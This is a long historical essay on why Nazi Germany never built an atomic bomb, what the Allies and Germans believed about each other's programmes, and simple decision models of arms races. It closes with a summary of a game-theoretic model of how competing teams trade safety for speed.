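Heisenberg gave a cautious speech to Speer and other senior figures on 4 June 1942. Soviet forces took the text from Berlin at the end of the war, and German historians received copies only in 2004. Heisenberg reported that a small assembly in Leipzig, containing about 150 litres of heavy water and 600 kilograms of uranium metal, had multiplied neutrons for the first time, and that a version with three to six times the diameter should work as a reactor. He said only one thing about the bomb, which was that once a reactor existed, it did not seem impossible that scientists would one day obtain explosives a million times more effective than any before.

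He closed by arguing that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, and that Germany could hardly risk dropping it. If the war with the United States lasted several more years, he said, nuclear energy might suddenly play a decisive part in it.

Speer supported the research but did not order a bomb. He and the physicists expected one to take three or four years. Three years from that June would have been June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered. Speer apparently offered the scientists more than they wanted. When he proposed building cyclotrons at least as large as the American ones, Heisenberg declined because German physicists lacked experience with them. A cyclotron accelerates charged particles, and before there were reactors it was the only way to make enough plutonium to study.

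At the meeting, Germany's most famous physicist told Speer that such a weapon was possible and that the Americans might be after it. Speer had the authority to overrule the Army, but he still preferred other projects.

### What Germany spent

The budgets support this. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) compare the German uranium project with two large weapons programmes, the Manhattan Project and the V-2, the rocket Germany fired at London and Antwerp.

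| Project | Cost | People |
|---|---|---|
| German uranium project | 10 million marks | Fewer than 100 |
| V-2 rocket | 2 billion marks | About 60,000 camp inmates and forced labourers, besides the engineers |
| Manhattan Project | 2 billion dollars | About 125,000 at the peak |

About a third of the prisoners who worked on the V-2 died.

A dollar was worth about 2.5 marks in 1940, so the V-2 rocket cost about $800 million. The German economy was less than half the size of the American one, and relative to the size of each economy, the V-2 cost about nine-tenths as much as the Manhattan Project. Germany could therefore pay for a speculative weapon on the American scale, but it spent the money on a rocket, which cost 200 times as much as its uranium project. Popp and colleagues add that Speer started the rocket programme only after June 1942, when he had become convinced that an atomic bomb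 was futile.

Germany faced constraints besides money. Popp and colleagues think that a uranium-235 bomb was out of its reach. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, and by the end of the war they used nearly 1 per cent of American electricity. The same amount of power would have been about 3 per cent of German output in 1943, and similar plants in Germany would have been an easy target for bombers. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, cost much less, about $390 million, which was roughly half the cost of the V-2.

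Making enough plutonium for a bomb required a large reactor, and Germany was a long way from having one. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. At 100 megawatts, it would take 80 days to make the six kilograms needed for a bomb. The first American heavy-water reactor used 6.3 tonnes of heavy water and ran at only 0.3 megawatts, so it would have needed more than 70 years to make that much. The last German experiment, in 1945, had 1.4 tonnes of heavy water. Uranium metal was also short. The smallest enlargement that Heisenberg had described to Speer, tripling the diameter of the Leipzig assembly, would have taken 27 times as much material, or about 16 tonnes of metal, and Germany produced only about 13.7 tonnes in the whole war.

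Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had begun an all-out effort by about the middle of 1940, and even then with little chance of success. German scientists had only just learned, from an American article published that June, that a reactor should produce element 94 (plutonium). France fell the same month. Germany would therefore have had to start when its leaders thought they had no need of such a weapon, and by the time they did need one it was too late to begin.

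The historian Rainer Karlsch has argued that Germany got much further and tested some kind of nuclear device before the end of the war. Wellerstein takes Karlsch's archival work seriously but finds the evidence too thin for the claim. Some of the devices Karlsch describes are fusion bombs with no fission bomb to set them off, which Wellerstein says would not have worked. A supposed German bomb diagram that Karlsch and Walker published in 2005 uses the American word "plutonium", so somebody must have drawn it after the war. Most importantly, large programmes leave behind factories, payrolls and paperwork, and neither the American teams who searched Germany in 1945 nor later historians have found any for a German bomb.

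### Whether German scientists tried to build a bomb

Historians largely agree that Germany never made an industrial effort to build a bomb, but they disagree about what its scientists were doing. Walker argues in his 2024 book that whether Germany tried to build one depends on what "try" means. In his view, the Nazi state did not try, since it never made the vast industrial effort a bomb required, but the scientists did, since they worked as hard as possible with the people and materials they had. Popp and colleagues agree about the state but not about the scientists. They argue that Germany never began a bomb programme and that the uranium project was a scientific study of a new source of energy.

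Popp and colleagues rest much of their case on the survey of February 1942. It drew on about 140 secret reports, yet its technical chapters contain no work on how an explosion would develop, or on plutonium, although German scientists had known of that possibility for a year and a half. The survey covers the splitting of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but omits the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the reaction that makes a bomb work. Heisenberg's own account of the explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report and described something like a reactor running out of control. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of such a paper the greatest obstacle, because without one no official had grounds for committing large sums.

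Germany's neglect of equipment also suggests that its project was in no hurry to study plutonium. In 1939 the United States had nine working cyclotrons. Germany had only a very small accelerator at Bonn and a cyclotron under construction in Heidelberg, which its builder could not start until shortly before the end of the war. Germany captured a working cyclotron in Copenhagen, but Heisenberg helped block plans to bring it to Germany.

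Some of the documents fit Walker's reading better. At some point between the summers of 1940 and 1941, Weizsäcker applied for a patent on making element 94 in a reactor and using it in a bomb. He specified that there must be enough of it in one place for most of the neutrons to cause new fissions instead of escaping, which describes a critical mass without giving a number. The Army's survey estimated the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms, which was about right. A bare sphere of uranium-235 becomes critical at 52 kilograms, and surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons can reduce this to about 15. The Army's estimate was better than the 600 grams that Frisch and Peierls gave the British government, although nobody knows how the Army's scientists arrived at that figure.

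Walker also finds that the scientists became more ambivalent. In August 1941 a colleague of Heisenberg's filed a new reactor patent that left out explosives, and from then on the word "bomb" almost vanished from the institute's official papers. Walker sees no sign that Heisenberg ever held the work back, but thinks Heisenberg could have pushed harder for a weapon.

Popp and colleagues seem more convincing than Walker on the physics of the bomb. Walker has written that by the summer of 1942 nobody in Britain or the United States had a comprehensive understanding of it either. Reed answers that by the end of 1941 British and American reports had covered critical mass, explosive yield, triggering and the risk of a premature explosion, and that no German paper comes close. Reed is one of Popp's co-authors, so his judgment is not independent, but anyone can check it against the published reports.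 Walker is more convincing on intentions, because someone who patents a plutonium bomb or tells ministers about explosives of unimaginable power is doing more than studying a source of energy.

It is less clear that the lack of a similar memorandum held Germany back. Frisch and Peierls worked theirs out in a few days, and German theorists could presumably have done the same if anyone had asked. In 1942 the Army had a roughly correct estimate of the critical mass and a recommendation to expand the project, but still decided against expanding it. A German memorandum could have made a difference in 1940, when there was still time to act on it, but it would have had to persuade officers who believed they were about to win.

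For the Allies, the dispute is mainly about how quickly Germany could have changed its mind. On Walker's account, a spy in Berlin in 1941 would have met competent people who knew of two routes to a bomb and lacked only orders and factories. On the account of Popp and colleagues, those people had not begun to think about the weapon itself. The spy could not have promised in either case that Germany would never start a bomb program.

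### The Farm Hall recordings

After Germany's defeat, the Allies held ten German scientists for six months at Farm Hall, an English country house with microphones in the walls. Heisenberg, Hahn, Weizsäcker, Harteck and Diebner were among them. On 6 August 1945 they heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. At first several of them did not believe it.

The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, include Heisenberg's attempt to work out how much uranium such a bomb would need. He reasoned that the chain reaction has to run for about eighty generations, and that a neutron travels about six centimetres between collisions. A neutron changes direction at random each time, so after eighty steps it is typically only √80 × 6, or about 54 centimetres, from its starting point. Heisenberg took this as the radius of the bomb and put the weight at about a ton,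 though a ball of uranium that size would weigh more than 12 tonnes. He also wrongly assumed that the metal must hold a neutron's descendants for all eighty generations. Many of them can escape, so long as those that remain more than replace themselves.

Popp and colleagues take this as proof that Heisenberg had never made the calculation before. Walker calls it a temporary confusion. The first explanation is simpler, since a man who had once calculated the right answer would probably have remembered its rough size. But the Army's figure of 10 to 100 kilograms shows that other Germans had made a better estimate three years earlier, and Wellerstein warns against basing the whole history of the project on one man's calculation.

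The recordings are a poor guide to motives. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the eavesdroppers wrote down only what they thought important, mostly technical parts, and reused the discs. Most of the text survives only in English translation, and a transcript loses tone of voice. The speakers also contradicted one another. Weizsäcker suggested that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, called it absurd for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted success, and added that this might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Another colleague thought that everything would have been all right if Germany had gone all out in 1939.

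Within two days the ten men had agreed on a memorandum stating that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the means available in Germany. Max von Laue, the only one of them who had not worked on uranium, later called this account the *Lesart*, or "reading". Physics Today notes that almost every writer on the subject has since found support in the transcripts for what he already believed. The transcripts are probably most useful as evidence of technical knowledge, because the scientists had little reason to feign ignorance among themselves, and their astonishment at Hiroshima is hard to reconcile with a secret German bomb programme. They cannot settle why the Army withdrew in 1941, because Schumann and Emil Leeb, the general who headed Army Ordnance, were not at Farm Hall.

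### A decision that hardly depended on the Americans

The Germans based their decision on the cost of a bomb, the likely length of the war and their doubt that anyone could finish a bomb in time. American choices played a small part. Simple algebra shows when a government can reasonably ignore its rival's choices.

Let *s* be Germany's chance of finishing a bomb in time and *t* the Americans' chance. Let *V* be what a bomb is worth to Germany in any case, *D* the extra worth of having one if the Americans have one too, and *k* the cost of the project. If the Americans succeed, Germany suffers whether or not it has been working on a bomb of its own, so that loss drops out of the comparison. Building then pays only if

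*s*(*V* + *tD*) > *k*.

American progress affects the value of building only through *t*, which is multiplied by *s*. In the earlier example, *V* was 8 and Germany had a 5 per cent chance of success. If *D* is 10, building is worth 0.4 to Germany when the Americans are certain to fail and 0.9 when they are certain to succeed. At any cost above 0.9, Germany should stay out whatever the Americans do, so staying out is its dominant strategy. If Germany's chance of success is 50 per cent, these values rise to 4 and 9. At a cost of 6, Germany should then build if it expects the Americans to succeed and stay out if it does not.

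A rival's progress can therefore frighten a country into a race only if the country thinks it has a fair chance of finishing. The British and American committees of 1941 believed they could have a bomb within two to four years. The German Army believed that neither it nor the Americans could have one in time, which makes both *s* and *t* small.

Beliefs about America had some influence. Heisenberg told Speer that American work was a reason to continue, and Diebner's group gave it as a reason to expand. The argument helped keep a small research project going but did not produce a large one. The chance of success was so low that better knowledge of the American effort would probably not have led to a larger one either.

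## What each side believed about the other, and when

The Allies gradually lowered their estimates of the German atomic project between the summer of 1942 and the spring of 1945, faster in London than in Washington. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was among the last to accept that Germany had no bomb. German scientists, meanwhile, believed until August 1945 that they were ahead.

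### The American alarm of 1942

By 1942 Compton headed the Chicago laboratory that was designing the first reactor. On 22 June he warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans expected to have any. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, finds no intelligence behind this warning. Compton assumed that German physicists were as able and as well informed as American ones.

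Compton did, however, have one report that the Germans had a chain reaction going. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, traces it to a letter from Szilard three weeks earlier. Szilard had heard the story from a friend, who had heard it from a son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer, who had apparently heard it from his father. By July Compton was calling it "apparently reliable information" and guessed that the reactor had been running for two or three months. No German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction. Based on this report, Compton warned that Germany might within months drop bombs that scattered radioactive material, and some Chicago scientists sent their families to the country before Christmas.

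Other scientists based their dates on American schedules. The chemist Harold Urey assumed that the Germans had a year's start. The Americans needed two years to get a separation plant running, so he expected the Germans to have one within a year, by the summer of 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner worked from American production plans and reached a similar date. The only figure about Germany in these estimates was the head start, which was a guess. Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do what one would do oneself.

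Some of the evidence for a German project was already more than two years old when alarm about it peaked in 1942. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist whom the Germans had forced out as director of the Berlin physics institute, reached the United States in January 1940. He reported that practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics was going in and out of the institute. Houghton thinks the alarm peaked in 1942 because American laboratories were making progress. In the first half of that year, American estimates of the critical mass fell and the expected force of the explosion roughly tripled, so a German bomb looked easier to build too.

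This inference is sound about feasibility, since nuclear physics is the same in Berlin as in Chicago. But a German bomb also required Germany to make a serious effort to build one, and American experiments were not evidence of that. In those same months the German Army was handing the project back to civilians.

Wellerstein considers Compton's fear genuine but points out that it also served his aim of speeding up the American programme. Sincere advocates can still distort a government's picture of a threat, because the people who know most about a new weapon are usually those whose work will grow if the threat is real. Hardly anyone in Washington had both the knowledge to argue that the German project was small and a reason to do so.

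In the summer of 1942 Bush tried to find German plants by looking for their likely demand for electricity and cooling water. He gave up in September because Germany had enlarged many of its power stations and could have run a plant from the existing grid without anyone noticing. In December he told the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff that "almost no real information is available" and that the Germans might be six months or a year ahead, about what scientists had guessed in June.

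Some ways of asking about the German project would also have revealed the Allied one. In October two physicists on the American project, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, learned that Heisenberg was to lecture in Zurich. They considered sending someone to question him, then realised that any question about a bomb would reveal that the Allies were working on one. They proposed instead that Weisskopf kidnap him, but the military authorities refused.

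### British doubts and Groves's refusal

In September 1943 Brigadier General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, took over atomic intelligence as well. Houghton credits him and his staff with knowing the danger of mirror-imaging, but they seem to have corrected for it mainly in one direction. Oppenheimer, by then the scientific head of Los Alamos, warned that the Germans might have found a way to separate isotopes in a kitchen sink. Groves feared that they would make plutonium quickly by ignoring safety and exposing Jewish prisoners to the radiation. Both men were imagining how the Germans might find the problem easier than the Americans had, but the German Army had judged it too hard to solve in time.

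The Allies learned a good deal about German rockets, partly because people could see the test flights, but very little about German uranium work. American analysts in Groves's organisation took this silence as a sign of exceptional secrecy. When German journals printed articles on atomic physics and isotope separation that American censors would have stopped, the analysts took those as deception. But an observation can support a belief only if the opposite observation would have weakened it, so analysts who took both silence and publication as signs of a bomb could learn nothing from German journals. Open publication was in fact fairly good evidence that no one in authority in Berlin thought the subject urgent.

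The British judged the German project more accurately than the Americans did. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that it was making no real progress. They had a spy in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer. They could follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were in charge of a secret weapon, and they saw no sign of construction on an industrial scale. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of reviews of Houghton's later book by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, the political scientist Joshua Rovner adds that British codebreakers read thousands of German messages and found no compelling evidence of a bomb project. He notes that the Americans gave this less weight because they had no direct access to the source.

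At about the same time, Bohr, who had reached the United States in December, told Groves's intelligence officer Robert Furman about Heisenberg's visit to Copenhagen. If he told the story as he wrote it down after the war, Furman heard the more alarming claim that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Bohr's news was more than two years old and predated the Army's withdrawal. But he was a famous physicist describing what Heisenberg had told him directly, whereas the British were reasoning largely from what their agents had not seen.

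On 17 January 1944 Groves answered in a letter to the British field marshal Sir John Dill. He agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while there were definite reasons for doubt. He first wanted someone to explain away the repeated reports that Germany had enough uranium and the early interest of its scientists.

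Germany had taken more than 1,000 tons of uranium material from Belgium, and its scientists had started early. The innocent explanation was that the German Army had lost interest and much of the uranium was in storage, but nobody could show this from outside the country. Groves could therefore get the proof he was asking for only by invading Germany. Allied teams found about 1,000 tons of the material at a plant in Staßfurt in April 1945.

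In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that the United States "had been in a serious race with Germany", and that the Germans had probably been ahead at the beginning. At the same meeting, Vannevar Bush told them that the Americans were probably well ahead, given the heavy bombing of German industry. Wellerstein notes the change of tense between Stimson's two statements. By June, Stimson was using the German threat to justify what the government had already done.

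No single discovery between the two briefings seems to explain the change. Reports supporting the later view had been accumulating for months, and the American project had advanced considerably. That progress could have made the Americans less worried about Germany even without new information about the German project.

### The Alsos mission

Groves had meanwhile created Alsos, a unit of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies to seize German papers, materials and physicists. Its first expedition, to southern Italy in the winter of 1943 to 1944, found little about uranium. A larger unit went to France that summer. Its scientific head, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, had known Heisenberg since the 1920s. He had not worked on the Manhattan Project, so he could not betray its secrets if the Germans caught him.

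In Paris in August, Joliot-Curie told the team which German physicists had visited or used his laboratory. This helped to establish who was involved in the project but not how far they had got. In late November, Goudsmit and a colleague read the papers that Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg, where he had been working at the university before he fled. The papers showed that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235, and Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time.

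Even then Groves wanted confirmation. In December 1944 the German offensive in the Ardennes surprised Allied intelligence, which cast doubt on its other findings. An Alsos team went to examine the site of an unusually destructive V-2 explosion near Antwerp, in case it had been a small nuclear one. As late as March 1945, Groves wrote only that the Strasbourg evidence tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. He seems to have been fully convinced once Alsos had seized the Haigerloch reactor and the leading German scientists that April and May. Many at Los Alamos had concluded by the end of 1944 that the Germans were behind, though only the physicist Joseph Rotblat left because of it.

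Goudsmit published a memoir of the mission in 1947. Mott (1948) observed in *Alsos*, his review of it in *Nature*, that the Allies had certain proof only from Strasbourg onwards, and that Goudsmit did not say whether earlier evidence had been enough to show that a German bomb was most unlikely. The documents that Wellerstein has collected suggest that it was, from about the end of 1943. Another of the reviewers in Jackson and colleagues, Timothy McDonnell, argues that the Americans could be confident only after the invasion gave them access to German scientists and laboratories. Both views can be right, because the Allies had good grounds for thinking a German bomb much less likely a year before they had proof. How much that year matters depends on how low their estimate of that likelihood had to be to change what they did.

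### What the Germans knew of the Manhattan Project

German knowledge of the American project was far worse. Walther Gerlach, the physicist who ran the German uranium work from January 1944, was among the scientists at Farm Hall. Two days before Hiroshima, he told the others that when a British officer asked what they had known of enemy uranium research, he had replied, "Absolutely nothing. All the information we got was absurd." *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) describes the little information that did reach Germany. A contact in Switzerland reported to Heisenberg that the Americans had built a heavy-water plant. This was true, but the Americans had built such plants as a reserve, and their main reactors used graphite.

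Better evidence of German ignorance comes from a list of questions that Germany sent to one of its agents in the United States early in 1945. The Federal Bureau of Investigation controlled the agent's radio, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, passed the questions to the White House. The Germans asked where the Americans made heavy water, how their laboratories protected people from neutrons, and what coating they put on uranium metal. Wellerstein thinks that whoever wrote the questions was trying to build a reactor, not to uncover a bomb project. The list did not mention isotope separation or the enormous graphite reactors at Hanford.

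The one specific warning that reached a leading German physicist was false. In 1964 Heisenberg recalled that in about July 1944 an aide to Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had brought him a message from Lisbon that the Americans were threatening to drop an atomic bomb on Dresden within six weeks unless Germany sued for peace. Heisenberg said he had answered that an American bomb was extremely unlikely, though not impossible, because it would need an enormous industrial effort and he could not imagine that the Americans had already made one.

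Wellerstein (2013), in *Heisenberg's Dresden story*, compares this with what Heisenberg said at Farm Hall. Heisenberg first said there that he had answered with a firm no. After he came to believe the news of Hiroshima, he claimed to have said it was absolutely possible. The man who asked him was from the Foreign Office in one version and a senior SS officer in another. Someone probably did ask him, because he told the story several times at Farm Hall, little more than a year after the event, but his account of his own answer is less reliable. The first version is the most believable, since he gave it before he had any reason to look far-sighted.

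Groves may have started the rumour by accident. In June 1944 he was writing false messages in the name of captured German agents who had come through Portugal. His security staff wanted to report that the Americans were doing no atomic work. Groves thought Berlin was more likely to believe in a small academic effort, so he named universities and people who had nothing to do with the project. Wellerstein wonders whether somebody garbled this into the Dresden threat, but admits there is little evidence. If so, the exaggeration helped Groves, because Heisenberg dismissed the threat as absurd, whereas a report that no well-known American physicist was working on fission might have made him suspicious.

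German scientists had one good clue that others were working in secret, because British and American journals had stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody was citing his work on the subject, and inferred that the Americans had a secret project. Hahn wrote in 1964 that he and his colleagues had also concluded from the silence that others were doing secret work, but that none of them thought anyone could finish a bomb during the war. Hindsight may have shaped his account, but if it is accurate, the Germans knew roughly what the Americans were attempting and wrongly believed they could not finish it before the war ended.

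Each side judged the other by itself. Compton reasoned that the Germans could do whatever the Americans could. Heisenberg and his colleagues had found a bomb too hard to build in wartime, and assumed that everyone else would too. They also believed that their reactor research led the world, and expected the Allies to want to buy it after the war. According to Time, Goudsmit told the Senate that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons "a hundred years away" and the Allies even further from success. The hundred years must be an exaggeration or a loose remark by one man, because German History in Documents and Images puts the estimate they gave Speer in June 1942 at three to five years or more. Goudsmit's parents had died at Auschwitz, so he was not a detached witness, but the Farm Hall transcripts support his point about German confidence.

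### Whether secrecy kept Germany out of the race

American secrecy may help explain why nobody in Berlin reconsidered building a bomb in the three years after the German Army withdrew from the uranium project in the winter of 1941 to 1942. It cannot explain the withdrawal itself, because at that point the Americans had barely decided to build a bomb and had no plants for a spy to find.

In the earlier calculation, building a bomb was worth *s*(*V* + *tD*) to Germany, where *s* was its own chance of finishing in time and *t* the American chance. That calculation held *s* fixed, but a spy's report on the construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford would have raised Germany's estimate of *s* as well as *t*, because it would have shown that well-informed people with a great deal of money at stake thought a bomb was feasible. With the earlier illustrative values of 8 for *V* and 10 for *D*, building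 is worth 0.4 if Germany puts *s* at 5 per cent and *t* at zero. If the report raises *s* to 20 per cent and *t* to 50 per cent, building is worth 0.2 × (8 + 5), or 2.6. If building costs 1, the report would change Germany's decision from staying out to building.

Details of the American project could have mattered to the Germans as much as its existence. A single reliable report that American reactors used graphite would have shown German physicists that they had been wrong to rule it out as a moderator.

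Even so, a German programme that started in 1943 would almost certainly have failed, since Popp and colleagues put the last realistic starting date in the middle of 1940. It might have helped the Allies by diverting labour and materials from weapons that worked. Sir Henry Tizard, a British scientific adviser, had a similar idea before the war. According to *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (Preston, 2016), he suggested planting false information about a British bomb project, which did not yet exist, to make the Germans anxious. No one acted on the idea. In 1939 the bluff would have been dangerous, because it could have persuaded Germany to try to build a bomb while there was still time. It would have been much less risky in 1943, but by then the Allies had a real project to hide.

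### How much evidence would have been enough

Groves's letter to Dill makes more sense as a decision under uncertainty than as an estimate of the facts. He agreed with the British about what was probable but disagreed about what to do, because one possible mistake was much worse than the other. In the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, Rovner describes the harm from a false alarm in this war as marginal and the harm from missing a German bomb as enormous.

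An example with invented numbers shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose that the Allies start with a 50 per cent belief that a German bomb project exists. They then search for it. A search has a 30 per cent chance of missing a real project, and never finds one that is not there. If the first search finds nothing, the chance that a project exists is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15/0.65,

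or about 23 per cent. A second empty search brings it down to about 8 per cent. The Allies have learned a great deal, since they began by thinking a project as likely as not and now think the odds are about eleven to one against.

The Allies should keep building their own bomb as long as the probability that the German project is real is above *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of building and *L* is the loss their bomb would prevent if the project is real. If the feared loss is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2 per cent. Neither search then changes the decision, because the probability starts at 50 per cent and falls only to 23 per cent after the first search and 8 per cent after the second.

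On these numbers, however, more searching would eventually change it. A third empty search lowers the probability to 2.6 per cent, and a fourth takes it below 1 per cent. This assumes that the searches are independent, but real searches often miss the same kinds of project. Bush's study of power stations would have missed a plant that ran from the existing grid, and aerial photographs would probably have missed a process that fitted into a small building. Suppose that one real project in ten is impossible for any search to find, and that a single search still has a 30 per cent chance overall of missing a real project.

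| Searches that find nothing | Probability of a project, no shared blind spot | Probability of a project, one in ten undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9% |

In the last column the probability never falls below about 9 per cent, however often the Allies look. To get it under 2 per cent, they would have to be almost sure of detecting any German project. Oppenheimer's "kitchen sink" idea, that a bomb might be made by some cheap and invisible method, was therefore an important part of Groves's case. Once he took it seriously, no amount of looking from outside could reassure him, and only capturing the scientists and their papers could. But the idea was weak by 1944, because the Americans had learned at huge expense how much industrial plant a bomb needed. Wellerstein remarks that to keep believing in it, one had to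 start imagining the Germans performing miracles.

Groves was being prudent to the extent that the losses from his response were small compared with the danger. The United States was already committed to destroying the German government, so it lost little by continuing to look for a German bomb. Continuing to build its own is harder to judge, because Rovner's marginal cost leaves out the earlier arrival of nuclear weapons, which people who think there was no race regard as the main harm. If that counts as a serious loss, *C* is much larger and the threshold is higher. The threshold also rises if building offers only partial protection. If an Allied bomb would have had only an even chance of deterring a German one, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent, and the third search in the simpler example would be enough to justify stopping.

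Rovner gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of a harmful false alarm. If the proposed response is a war that would do a fifth as much harm as the feared loss, it is justified only when the probability of a real weapons project is above 20 per cent. One empty search of the kind described would leave that probability at 23 per cent, and a second would bring it below 20 per cent, ruling out the war.

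The same reasoning can justify anything if the feared loss has no upper limit, since *C*/*L* is then practically zero and some doubt always remains. Wellerstein thinks this tempted Groves, who found it convenient to point to the uncertainty. Groves could have guarded against it by saying in advance what evidence would make him stop. He partly did this when he told Dill what he wanted explained, but nobody outside Germany could have explained it.

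Another safeguard is to apply the same standard to every possible rival, which the Americans did not do. Houghton notes that they made little effort to investigate Japan. They assumed that it lacked the ore, the industry and enough physicists, and they were further reassured by the absence of any sign of interest, though they found the same absence suspicious in Germany. Some of this difference was justified, because Germany did have the ore, the industry and the physicists. But Japan also had a small atomic project, which the Americans missed through the same reasoning that Groves would not accept from the British.

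The way intelligence was organised probably added to the bias. Rovner suggests that Groves's unit may have been short-sighted because its existence depended on the assumption that Germany might build a bomb, and he points out that larger agencies with wider duties got closer to the truth. But another reviewer, Nancy Gallagher, notes that Groves's people also hoped to find Germany behind, since that would make the war easier to win.

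After the war, American officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet program. They expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Gallagher suggests that Groves and others clung to the later date because it supported their case against sharing control of atomic energy. Several scientists had predicted in 1945 that a Soviet bomb could come by 1949, but by then the government had largely stopped listening to them.

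## How a race changes the precautions builders take

Groves feared that the Germans would make plutonium quickly by ignoring safety. The Americans were under similar pressure, because any precaution that takes time or skilled people slows a project down. The four views of the race differ on how much danger this pressure adds. Someone who wants to race can treat the added danger as small compared with coming second, while someone who favours restraint may think it worse than losing. The models described so far cannot show how much danger the pressure adds, because they fix the danger in advance. RAND's model assumes a set harm if either country accelerates, and Roussel and colleagues give every racing country the same 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

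### Choosing how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each builder chooses its own level of precaution. The paper is about artificial intelligence, but its model applies to any technology race with a large first-mover advantage. Each of *n* teams has some capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's technology works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

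| Result | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins, and the technology is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins, and the technology is safe | 1 − *e* |
| The winner causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

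Each team's capability is drawn at random, with every value from 0 to *μ* equally likely. Taking fewer precautions can decide the race when *μ* is small, but differences in capability outweigh anything a team can gain that way when *μ* is large.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of researchers who know their staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. The description also fits the uranium committees of 1940 and 1941. (They also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's.)

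Since nothing distinguishes the teams beforehand, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose that one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the technology is safe with probability *s* whoever wins, and in that case the team gets *e* more by being the winner. The gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost:

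*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, that probability is 50 per cent.

Two teams can reach this point by a series of sensible replies. If one is completely careful, the other does best to lower its safety level to about 82 per cent. The best reply to that is about 70 per cent, then 62, and so on down to 50. Each team's expected payoff has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, while its chance of winning is still even. A promise to be careful would help both teams, but it would be hard to keep. A team that cut its safety from 100 to 90 per cent while its rival stayed careful would raise its chance of winning to 59.5 per cent and its payoff to about 0.54.

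| Change from the example with a 50% risk | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Enmity falls from 1 to 0.75 | 33% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0 |
| Three teams instead of two | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% |
| Skill counts for less (*μ* = 0.5) | 75% |
| Skill counts for more (*μ* = 1.5) | 25% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards methods in which cutting corners saves little time. The British and American merger removed a competitor, but it probably had little effect on anyone's caution, since neither ally much feared the other's success.

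Enmity, *e*, is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster, so the results depend on what counts as a disaster. Suppose a German victory is worth −10 to the Allies, the end of life on Earth −1,000, and their own safe success 0. Then *e* is only 0.01, and two teams take full precautions unless *μ* is below 0.02, which would mean that skill hardly matters. The model predicts recklessness only if defeat is nearly as bad as the accident. That is plausible if the accident is an explosion at a plant, but much less so if it would kill everyone.

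### How much a small lead is worth

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They consider two states, and the chance that one of them wins is

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and exp is the exponential function. The number *m* is decisiveness. At zero the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version. The table uses Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for states that know neither capability, again with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.

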